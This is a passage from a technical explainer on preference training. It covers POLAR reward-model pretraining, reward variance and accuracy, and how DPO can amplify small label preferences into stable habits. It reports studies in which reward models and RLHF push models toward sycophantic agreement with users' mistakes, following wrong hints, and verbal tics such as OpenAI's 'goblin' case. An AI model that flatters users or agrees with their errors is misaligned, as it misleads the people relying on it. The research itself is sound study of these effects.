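4. With the best response as the reference, fine-tuning teaches the reward model to score the second-best above the worst:

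$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(p,y_1,y_2) - r(p,y_1,y_3)\big)\big]$$

5. During reinforcement learning, the reward model compares each response from the policy with a good reference response.

In tests of human preferences, POLAR received the top-ranked response as its reference and had to score the second-ranked response above the third. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 81.0% of the time on science and technical questions, compared with 54.8% for the best other reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. It led WorldPM, a reward model about ten times larger, by an average of 5.8 points.

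It also did well in reinforcement learning. Across 20 benchmarks, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.36 to 56.33 with POLAR and to 49.64 with WorldPM. But POLAR had reference responses and the other reward models didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of pretraining. A further experiment with InternLM3 8B separated the two:

| Reward model used to train InternLM3 8B | Average score, 1.8B reward model | Average score, 7B reward model |
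|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Human rankings only | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings and references | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Full POLAR, with pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Adding references raised the average by 1.0 to 1.9 points, and pretraining added another 2.4 to 3.2. Training InternLM3 directly on the reference responses, without a reward model, left its average almost unchanged at 56.44.

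Pretraining counts any two responses from the same model as a match, whatever their quality, but fine-tuning depends entirely on which of those responses people prefer.

Pretraining doesn't make the reward model indifferent between them, though. For a reference $a$, the score that minimizes the pretraining loss is

$$r^*(p,a,y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid p,\ \text{same author as } a)}{P(y \mid p,\ \text{different author})} + c$$

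where $c$ is the same for every candidate $y$. A response gets a high score if the reference's author is more likely to write it than the other models are. Suppose the reference clearly came from a model that refuses a request 30% of the time, and the only other model in the pool refuses it 60% of the time. Judged only by whether it refuses, a refusal gets $\log(0.3/0.6) \approx -0.69$ and an answer gets $\log(0.7/0.4) \approx 0.56$. The answer scores higher even if the request is dangerous and a refusal would be better. If both models refused 30% of the time, refusals and answers would get the same score.

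After pretraining, the reward model therefore ranks one model's responses by how characteristic they are of that model, and features that are equally common in every model don't affect the ranking. Fine-tuning probably still works because many features that distinguish models, such as errors and tone, also vary among one model's responses. The reward model has already learned to detect these features, so fine-tuning can change the value it assigns to them.

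Dou and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Reward models trained without the pretraining stage still scored competitively on preference tests, which suggests that much of the ability to rank responses comes from the human rankings or the original language model. Pretraining made a clearer difference in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes as it trains. They break down their preference results by type of task, not by whether one model wrote both responses, so the results don't directly show accuracy on same-model pairs.

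### Accuracy and variance on the policy's own responses

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to score the policy's own responses, while benchmarks usually contain responses from other models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested how much this matters for Pythia 2.8B, a small language model. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human judgment. They then trained five new reward models on different mixtures of pairs sampled from Pythia and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset:

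| Share of training prompts with Pythia's own pairs | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Pythia's responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reward variance on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback scores highest on UltraFeedback but is the worst at ranking Pythia's responses. Its training data explain only part of the 17.5-point difference between its two scores. Pythia's responses also seem harder to rank, since even the reward model trained only on them reached 66.0%. The reward model trained on the even mixture did nearly as well as the best one on each test.

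The last row matters because a reward model can put responses in the right order and still teach slowly. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the starting model, reinforcement learning follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to the prompt. If all the likely responses get nearly the same reward, $r - \bar{r}$ is close to zero and the policy barely changes. The pure source detector is the extreme case. It can score 70% on a mixed test set, but it gives every response from the policy the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from it.

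Reward variance, the within-model variance of the reward model's scores, measures this spread. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. Variances are comparable only on a common scale, because multiplying every reward by 10 raises the variance 100-fold without separating good responses from bad ones any better, so the researchers normalized the rewards in their experiments.

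They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast. In the proof, the inaccurate reward model gives one good response a far higher score than all the others, so its errors in ranking the others have little effect. This result assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible response.

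To test the idea on a real language model, Razin and colleagues kept ArmoRM's rankings but compressed the differences between its scores. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate because it kept those rankings, but its variance was only 0.111. It improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the learned reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training with ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

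Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in ArmoRM's score after one epoch. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on Pythia's responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback. These negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from a handful of reward models, including the perfectly accurate one designed to make learning slow. A measure that averaged variance with accuracy on both kinds of response had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

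Tests with four public reward models also showed that accuracy and variance both matter. Policies trained with the highest-variance reward model gained the most on that model's own scores, but it was inaccurate, so their ArmoRM scores didn't improve correspondingly. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another.

The Pythia experiments used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. With GRPO, low reward variance might slow learning less but make small scoring errors more harmful.

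### Choosing the best of several responses

Reward models often have to pick the best of several responses, which is harder than choosing between two. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models and judges on prompts that each favored one of four writing styles. An 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork V2 ordered 69.97% of pairs correctly but picked the best of four responses only 49.16% of the time. No model tested exceeded 49.27% on the best-of-four task.

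Most of that drop occurs because the right response has to beat three competitors instead of one. A response that scores well against one competitor tends to score well against the others, so a 70% chance of winning each comparison gives a better chance of winning all three than the 34% expected if the comparisons were independent. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 70% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 47% on sets of four, close to the observed figure. The result therefore isn't evidence of a separate weakness in choosing among several responses. The responses also came from seven models instructed to write in different styles, so they weren't repeated draws from one model.

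Two other tests used responses sampled from a single model. In one, Fein and colleagues had five reward models each choose one of 64 answers from Llama 3.2 1B to each of 807 math questions. Four recent reward models chose a correct answer for 66% to 72% of the questions, compared with 33% for an older one. All five chose from the same answers, so the recent ones were clearly better at ranking one model's responses, at least when answers are either right or wrong.

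Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early version of Tulu, on seven benchmarks. The reward models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2, even though most of that benchmark mixes responses from different models. This suggests that RewardBench 2 measures more than the ability to recognize which model wrote a response. The researchers chose a fairly weak model because stronger models' responses were too often all correct, so the correlation may not hold for responses that are closer in quality.

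Doing well at this kind of selection doesn't guarantee good results in training either. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model, which started with an average benchmark score of 54.1. Three reward models based on Llama were better at choosing among its responses than any based on Tulu, but training with them raised the average only to 54.5–56.4. Nine reasonably good Tulu-based reward models, trained on preference data with similar prompts, raised it to 59.5–60.7.

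The Llama-based reward models may have given Tulu's responses too little reward variance, or they may have become unreliable as training changed those responses. Measuring their accuracy and reward variance on fresh responses throughout training would help distinguish these explanations.

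## How can chance differences become a stable tendency?

Training on preference labels makes a model more likely to produce the preferred responses and the features they share. Two responses sampled from the same model may differ only by chance, but if one kind of response is repeatedly preferred, training makes the model produce that kind more often from then on.

### Selection among draws

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. Let $s(x,y)$ be the amount of a trait in a response, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Let $\omega(x,y)$ be the factor by which a training update multiplies the probability of that response. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

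$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where the covariance runs over responses from the model before the update. (The full equation has a second term, but it is zero here because a refusal is still a refusal whichever version of the model wrote it.) Suppose an update multiplies the probability of every refusal by 1.1 in the model that refuses 30% of the time. The refusal rate rises to 33%, and the probability of every answer shrinks by a factor of about 0.957 to make room. The covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (1.1 - 0.957) = 0.03$.

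The equation doesn't depend on why the refusals gained probability. Annotators may have wanted refusals, or they may have wanted politeness and the refusals happened to be politer. Soubki and colleagues call the second case hitchhiking, because a trait that the reward doesn't target increases along with one that it does. Since the equation can't forecast $\omega$, they present it as a way to account for changes between model versions. But for DPO with simple labels, the loss shows where training is heading.

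### When the labels favor neither response

Suppose every label on a pair is a fair coin flip. Let $h = \beta[h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)]$ be the margin, which is the number inside DPO's logistic function when $y_1$ wins. When $y_2$ wins, that number is $-h$. The average loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}[-\log\sigma(h) - \log\sigma(-h)]$, and its gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(2\sigma(h) - 1\big)\nabla h$$

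When the labels are pure noise, the average gradient is zero at the start of training because the margin $h$ is zero. If $h$ later becomes positive or negative, training pulls it back to zero on average. Label noise alone therefore doesn't push the margin consistently in one direction. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses the same fact when it includes each pair twice, once in each order.

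A single label still pushes the model. At the first step its gradient is half of $\nabla h$ in one direction or the other, and these pushes cancel only over many labels. As with a reward model, $n$ coin-flip labels typically leave a chance gap of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. DPO's optimum divides that gap by $\beta$ to get the change in the log-odds of refusing, so a small error can have a large effect. For the 30% refuser and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a typical error would have these results:

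| Mixed pairs | Typical chance gap | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.20 | 5% or 76% |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | 19% or 45% |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | 26% or 34% |
| 100,000 | ±0.006 | 29% or 31% |

These figures assume that training fully fits the average label and that refusing is the only thing that matters. Chance determines whether the refusal rate goes up or down, and a new set of labels could reverse the direction, but the change persists in the trained model.

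Responses in a dataset also differ in many ways at once. With 10,000 coin-flip labels and 1,000 unrelated features, each present in 30% of responses, the feature most favored by chance would probably end up in around 45% of responses, though nobody could predict which one.

### How a 55% preference produces a 76% refusal rate

Unlike a chance difference, a consistent preference does not average out as more data are added. If annotators favor the refusal in a share $q$ of mixed pairs, the average gradient becomes $(\sigma(h) - q)\nabla h$. This is zero when $h = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so training pulls the margin $h$ toward that value. For $q = 0.55$, the value is about 0.20 rather than zero, which is also the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model.

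The relation between reward and policy behind DPO, solved for the policy, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If all refusals have the same reward and all answers have another, dividing the probability of one group by that of the other removes $Z(x)$. With $p$ as the refusal rate before training, $p^*$ as the optimal rate and $\Delta$ as the reward gap in favor of refusals,

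$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\Big)$$

With a gap of 0.20 and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$. They start at $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$ and end at about 3.2, which is a refusal rate of 76%. The table shows the same calculation for other preferences and penalties:

| Refusals preferred in | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
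|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of mixed pairs | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 51% | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| 55% | 76% | 39% | 34% |
| 60% | 96% | 49% | 39% |

The optimum matches the annotators' split only in special cases, for instance when $\beta$ is 1 and the model starts at 50%. A small $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so even a slight advantage in reward produces a large change.

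Repeating the process compounds the effect. If developers make the 76% model the new reference and collect new labels with the same 55% preference, the odds are multiplied by 7.4 again and the rate reaches 96%. Two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.05$.

All of this depends on knowing the 55% accurately. If it comes from 1,000 mixed pairs, its 95% margin of error is about 3 points, so the predicted refusal rate could be anywhere from 48% to 92%.

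The assumption that every mixed pair has the same gap also matters. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out that a behavior can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose refusals win 60% of comparisons with nine tenths of the answers, but only 1% with the remaining tenth, which are much better. Refusals then win 54% of mixed pairs, yet the average gap is about −0.09, and the optimal policy refuses less than before.

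Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of the result that allows rewards to vary within each group:

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_R - m_A)}{Z}$$

Here $m_R$ and $m_A$ are the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's refusals and answers, and $Z$ is the average over all its responses. In the 55% example, $m_R$ is 7.4 times $m_A$, and the formula gives the same rise of 46 points. Because of the exponential, a few responses with very high rewards can dominate the averages when $\beta$ is small, so changing the penalty can reverse the direction of the shift.

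The factor $p(1-p)$ is half the share of mixed pairs, in which one of two independent draws shows the behavior and the other doesn't. A behavior that varies a lot between draws appears in many mixed pairs, and its rate can also change the most. With the same reward gap, a refusal rate of 1% would rise only to about 7%, and training could not select a behavior that the model never shows.

### Amplification in practice

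Ferrara and colleagues tested amplification with a bias of known size. They signed existing responses with first names associated with women or men and with Black or white people, then simulated 60 annotators who favored some names over others. When a pair contained identical responses whose names differed only in the race they suggested, the Black-coded name won about 67% of the time, even though a third of the annotators leaned the other way. DPO then raised the probability of signing with a Black-coded name from 51.7% to 99.1% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 52.1% to 98.6% in an 8-billion-parameter model.

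They found a less extreme effect with real annotators in the MultiPref dataset. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. DPO increased the average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens for the smaller model and from 310 to 378 for the larger one. Some of that increase may be an improvement, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

The same annotators favored responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, almost equally strongly. But DPO raised the smaller model's use of Markdown only from 58.3% to 61.8%, which is within the variation between training runs, and the larger model's use hardly changed. The measure corrects for length, so it leaves out any Markdown that came with longer answers. The need for a list may also depend mostly on the prompt, which would leave little variation between responses to the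 same prompt for training to select. However, Ferrara and colleagues found that the reward implied by the trained policy had come to favor Markdown. A bias in the labels can thus affect how the model scores responses without much effect on what it writes.

Judges can also pass on their preferences to the models trained on their labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on labels that always favored the answer from the larger of two models, probably because GPT-4o favors longer answers. Very few biased pairs may be enough to start the process. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding less than 1% biased data to a dataset cleared of format bias gave reward models a strong preference for particular formats, which later training exploited.

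Another consistent preference is for ordinary responses. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favor responses that are likely under the base model (the model before this kind of training), even among equally correct ones. Suppose a model gives one good response 70% of the time and an equally good one 30% of the time, and annotators prefer the more common response in 52% of comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum raises the more common response's share to about 84%. Collecting more labels would only make the 52% estimate more precise, so it wouldn't prevent this loss of variety.

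Agreement with the user is a more serious case. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user had either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers also used a reward model to choose the best of several ordinary responses. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen response agreed with the mistake more often on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

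This experiment shows the effect of selection without any training. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its predecessor, but that comparison alone doesn't show that the reward model's preference caused the increase.

A model can develop a stable tendency even when the labels are correct. Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each prompt included a hint from a user. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 25% of the time (chance level with four options) or 10% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect.

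The 25% condition resembles coin-flip labels, because following the hint brought no advantage on average. At 50%, following the hint earned twice as much as guessing, so the bias wasn't small. But training lasted only 100 updates with 16 questions each, and the model came to follow wrong hints even on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a chance feature spread through a widely used product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced much of the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78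 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

During training, mentions also rose without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded responses contain the word, the model uses it more, and developers train on some of the model's own responses. GPT-5.5's training data contained many such examples. This is OpenAI's account of its own investigation, not a controlled experiment, and the 76.2% figure doesn't measure how large the reward differences were. Still, the process started with the kind of difference that random sampling produces, where one response to a problem mentions a goblin and another doesn't.

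Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report that even judgments of seemingly meaningless differences, including preference labels, have shifted small models' preferences.

These studies show that training can turn a clear majority preference into a near-universal habit, but none tested a label preference as weak as 55%, so the increase from 55% to 76% has only been calculated.

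### Stopping short and overshooting

Training often ends before the model reaches the optimum. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with names, the labels and $\beta = 0.1$ imply that the smaller model should sign with a Black-coded name more than 99.9% of the time. It did so 99.1% of the time, which is only about two thirds of the predicted change in log-odds. The same shortfall would be much more visible with a weaker preference. If the model that initially refuses 30% of the time moved two thirds of the way to its optimum in log-odds, it would end up refusing about 62% of the time instead of 76%.

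A follow-up experiment suggests that the length of training is the reason. Ferrara and colleagues trained the biased model on pairs that differed only in the name. The loss included a fixed adjustment, and its optimum was an even split. After 1,000 updates, the rates for the two favored kinds of name had fallen from 96% and 99% to 74% and 75%. Stronger adjustments moved the model further, almost one for one, which suggests that the limited number of updates left it short of the optimum by a roughly constant amount.

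The pressure on a trait can also fade. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it learned to solve math problems. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, but most of that change came in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving afterward.

Overshooting has several causes. A flexible model can memorize individual labels and keep widening the margins long after it has learned the average preference. DPO also controls only the relative probability of the two responses. Both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected response's falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has compared. This decline in the preferred response's probability is called log-likelihood displacement. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports it in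 training on real instruction-following data. The theory assumes enough data to cover all possible responses, which no real dataset does.

*ECHO* (2026) documents a more severe failure. DPO and similar methods barely penalize a shift in the model's internal state that affects preferred and rejected responses alike. This shift can grow until the model keeps repeating one token, even though it still ranks new pairs accurately. Across training runs, ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with an outside judge's ratings, so accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor way to detect this failure.

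A bias can also look harmless in the training data and grow once the model writes its own responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the reward implied by a DPO-trained model correlates weakly with response length on the original pairs, but substantially on the model's own responses. It also cites evidence that once a model has moved far enough from its starting point, further training on a learned reward makes its responses worse by the true standard.

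However, an extreme result doesn't prove that training overshot the optimum, which in the names experiment was itself close to 100%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that, when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, the optimal policy often concentrates its probability on a few responses. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance from the starting model.) *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward this concentration to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. In such cases, longer or more careful training toward the same objective would bring the model closer to the extreme.

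## Does it help to make the two responses differ on purpose?

Two independent draws from one model may hardly differ. A developer who wants a clearer difference can use a different prompt for each response, for example by asking once for a harmless answer and once for a harmful one. The same model still writes both responses, but the prompts create a stable difference between them.

### One model, two prompts

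Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, built a training method on this idea. The name stands for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. They tested it on two early LLaMA models from Meta, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The method works as follows:

1. Take a conversation that stops where the assistant should reply.
2. Make two versions of it that differ only in a short description placed before the reply, such as "(ethical response)" and "(toxic response)".
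3. Have the base model write one response to each version.
4. Mark the response to the positive prompt as preferred, without anyone reading either response.
5. Train a reward model on these pairs, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it.

For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and picked one at random for each conversation. They also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies, to increase the contrast.

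They compared this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In their version, the base model wrote two independent responses to the unmodified prompt and then judged them itself. The label was the probability it gave to each response being better.

Yang and colleagues argue that independently sampled responses are often so alike that the judge's errors outweigh the real differences. In one of their examples, a user wanted to call someone an offensive name, and both responses went along with it. The judge still gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, a stronger preference than it showed on about 60% of the pairs. With contrasting prompts, one response advised against the idea and the other encouraged it.

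To compare the resulting reward models, the researchers measured how often each one agreed with human labels from Anthropic's data:

| Model that produced the pairs | Harmlessness, RLAIF | Harmlessness, RLCD | Helpfulness, RLAIF | Helpfulness, RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.6% | 52.4% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA 30B | 45.7% | 55.9% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

The largest difference, 52.4% against 35.6%, is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. Random labels would give about 50%, so a reward model that is right only 35.6% of the time has learned to favor the wrong response. Reversing its choices would make it right 64.4% of the time, better than RLCD. The researchers suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may pick the worse one because the question contains the word "harmful". When they added worked examples to the judge's prompt, the 30B version of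 RLAIF reached 57.0% on harmlessness, slightly above RLCD.

The helpfulness results are a fairer test of the argument because the judge did better than chance. RLCD's advantage there was 3.8 points with the 7B model and 0.5 points with the 30B model, and the second figure is well within the margin of error.

The positive prompt alone does not explain RLCD's success with the 7B model. When the researchers used that prompt for both RLAIF responses, GPT-4 still preferred the RLCD-trained model's answers in 71% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the task. But that version of RLAIF still used the same weak judge, so the result doesn't show how much of RLCD's advantage came from contrast and how much came from avoiding the judge.

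### Labeling by prompt or by reading

Another experiment isolated the labels. Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting responses but had the base model judge them, as in RLAIF, instead of labeling them by prompt. They trained one language model on each set of labels and asked GPT-4 which model's answers were better. The table shows how often it chose the model trained on prompt-based labels:

| What GPT-4 compared | Pairs from LLaMA 7B | Pairs from LLaMA 30B |
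|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness on ordinary requests | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Quality of story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

With the 7B model, labeling responses by the prompts that produced them worked far better than having the model read and label them. With the 30B model, this advantage nearly disappeared on harmlessness, and prompt-based labels did clearly worse on outlines. The larger model could evidently tell the responses apart well enough to label them itself.

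The loss on outlines is less certain than it looks from the percentage, because the relabeling experiment had no human raters. In the main comparison between RLCD and RLAIF at 30B, GPT-4 preferred the RLAIF outlines 64% of the time, while human raters slightly preferred the RLCD outlines.

### Sampling variation returns

A prompt can shift a model's responses only on average. Suppose the amount of some attribute in a response, such as harmlessness, follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ under either prompt, and the positive prompt raises its average by $d$. The difference between the two responses then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. The prompt-based label is right whenever this difference is positive, which happens with probability

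$$P(\text{label is right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label is right 76% of the time when $d = s$ and 92% of the time when $d = 2s$. In the remaining cases, the negative prompt happened to produce the better response and the label is wrong.

Sampling still accounts for much of the difference within a pair. The expected squared difference is $d^2 + 2s^2$, where the $2s^2$ comes from sampling. This term is two thirds of the total when $d = s$ and one third when $d = 2s$.

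Yang and colleagues checked their labels with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. For pairs from the 7B model, it agreed with the prompt-based labels on 54% of harmlessness pairs and 68% of helpfulness pairs. For the 30B model, the rates were 60% and 74%. If the reward model made no errors, these rates would correspond to shifts of only about $0.14s$ to $0.9s$. The true shifts were probably larger, because the reward model did make errors, which would pull agreement toward 50%. Even so, the prompts seem to have produced a modest difference in quality, with chance reversing many of the pairs.

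The errors fall mostly where they do the least damage. If the two responses actually differ by $x$, the better one gets the winning label with probability

$$P(\text{label is right} \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d\,x}{s^2}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward gap of $dx/s^2$. Under these assumptions, labeling by prompt is therefore equivalent to using an annotator who judges only the attribute and gives it more weight when the prompts contrast more strongly. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues with $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, prompt-based labels were right on 57.4% of the closest pairs ($x \le 0.2$). A judge whose errors were as large as the spread between draws was right on 52.8% of similarly close pairs of independent draws.

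### When a judge does better

The same model shows how skilled a judge has to be before reading the responses is better than relying on the prompt. Suppose the judge estimates the attribute in each response with an independent error whose standard deviation is $e$, and prefers the response with the higher estimate. On independent draws, it is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{e}$$

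Contrasting prompts make the judge's task easier, because the responses differ more on average:

| How the label is chosen | Independent draws ($d = 0$) | $d = s$ | $d = 2s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the prompt | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| By a poor judge ($e = 4s$) | 58% | 60% | 64% |
| By a middling judge ($e = s$) | 75% | 79% | 87% |
| By a good judge ($e = s/4$) | 92% | 94% | 97% |

Prompt-based labels are much more accurate than a poor judge's once the prompts have a real effect, but less accurate than a good judge's at every contrast shown. The good judge is as accurate on independent draws as the prompt is at $d = 2s$. The results from the 7B and 30B models fit this pattern, though Yang and colleagues did not measure $s$ or $e$. So how much label noise matters depends on the labeler's skill relative to the variation between draws.

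A good judge can also create contrast by selection, as the developers of LLM-jp-4 did when they kept the best and worst of four draws. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true difference between the two selected responses averages

$$\frac{2.06\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

This is about $2s$ for the good judge and only $0.5s$ for the poor one, whose top and bottom choices mostly reflect its own errors. With a good judge, selecting from four ordinary draws produces about as much contrast as using a pair of prompts at $d = 2s$, without leaving traces of a special prompt in either response. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* also describes telling the judge not to penalize differences in the length of the reasoning, since those could otherwise determine which responses looked best.

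Today's judges are far more capable than LLaMA 30B, but they can still struggle with responses from one model. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected two sets of answers to 650 questions. In one set, six models of very different ability each wrote one answer per question. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Judges compared every pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers counted how often the two verdicts conflicted, including a tie in one order and a preference in the other:

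| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Different people judged the two orders, so the last row measures disagreement between people rather than one person's inconsistency. The judges are from 2025, and current judges may do better.

Close calls are more common when one model wrote all the answers, so we should expect some contradictory verdicts. The table shows that capable judges still find many same-model pairs hard to separate, but not that training with contrasting prompts would produce a better model.

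Contrast may also help for reasons other than more accurate labels. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that a larger gap between responses seems to help mainly because the chosen response tends to be better when the gap is larger. Making the rejected response deliberately bad widens the gap without improving the chosen one. Yang and colleagues also suggest using weaker contrasts for stronger models, and even making the two responses more alike than independent samples would be if the judge is good enough to label them accurately.

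### What the prompt leaves behind

Labeling by prompt also changes what the reward model is trained to recognize. As in POLAR's pretraining, the best-fitting score is a log ratio of probabilities. With $x_+$ and $x_-$ as the two versions of prompt $x$, it is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x_+)}{\pi(y \mid x_-)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. Any feature that differs in frequency between the two prompts affects the score, whether or not it makes the response better.

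Suppose 20% of responses to the positive prompt open with "Sorry", compared with 5% of responses to the negative prompt, and that the opening is unrelated to the rest of the response. The best-fitting reward model then gives this opening an advantage of

$$\log\frac{0.20}{0.05} - \log\frac{0.80}{0.95} \approx 1.56$$

If the original model opens with "Sorry" 10% of the time, training to the optimum would raise that to 35% at $\beta = 1$, 71% at $\beta = 0.5$, and nearly 100% at $\beta = 0.1$. All three rates are well above the 20% that the positive prompt produced.

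Yang and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. When their descriptions mentioned politeness, the trained model quickly learned to begin most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of those mentions. In a version that asked only for harmlessness, the model often avoided harm by giving answers unrelated to the conversation.

Some repetition remained in the main harmlessness experiment with the 7B model. In samples of 10,000 words, 66% of three-word sequences from the RLCD-trained model were distinct, compared with 97% for RLAIF. The researchers attribute this to repetitive wording in refusals, many of which were appropriate. The reward model may therefore have learned to favor useful behavior along with a narrow range of wording.

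To limit such traces, they recommend prompts that differ as little as possible in wording. This keeps out differences caused by the form of the prompt, but it can't remove habits that the model associates with being harmless or helpful. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynaCF* that reward models also often rely on superficial cues in ordinary preference data. Labeling by prompt makes this risk worse because nobody checks whether the cue belongs to the better response.

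In a follow-up, *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) generated pairs with contrasting prompts and scored them using the ratio of each response's probabilities under the two prompts. They used the scores in DPO with Llama 2 models and report better results than standard training on human labels. Such a score can reveal pairs in which chance reversed the intended order. It doesn't distinguish a response that is probable under the positive prompt because it is good from one that is probable because it starts with "Sorry", since both raise the same ratio.

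### Values that ordinary draws leave out

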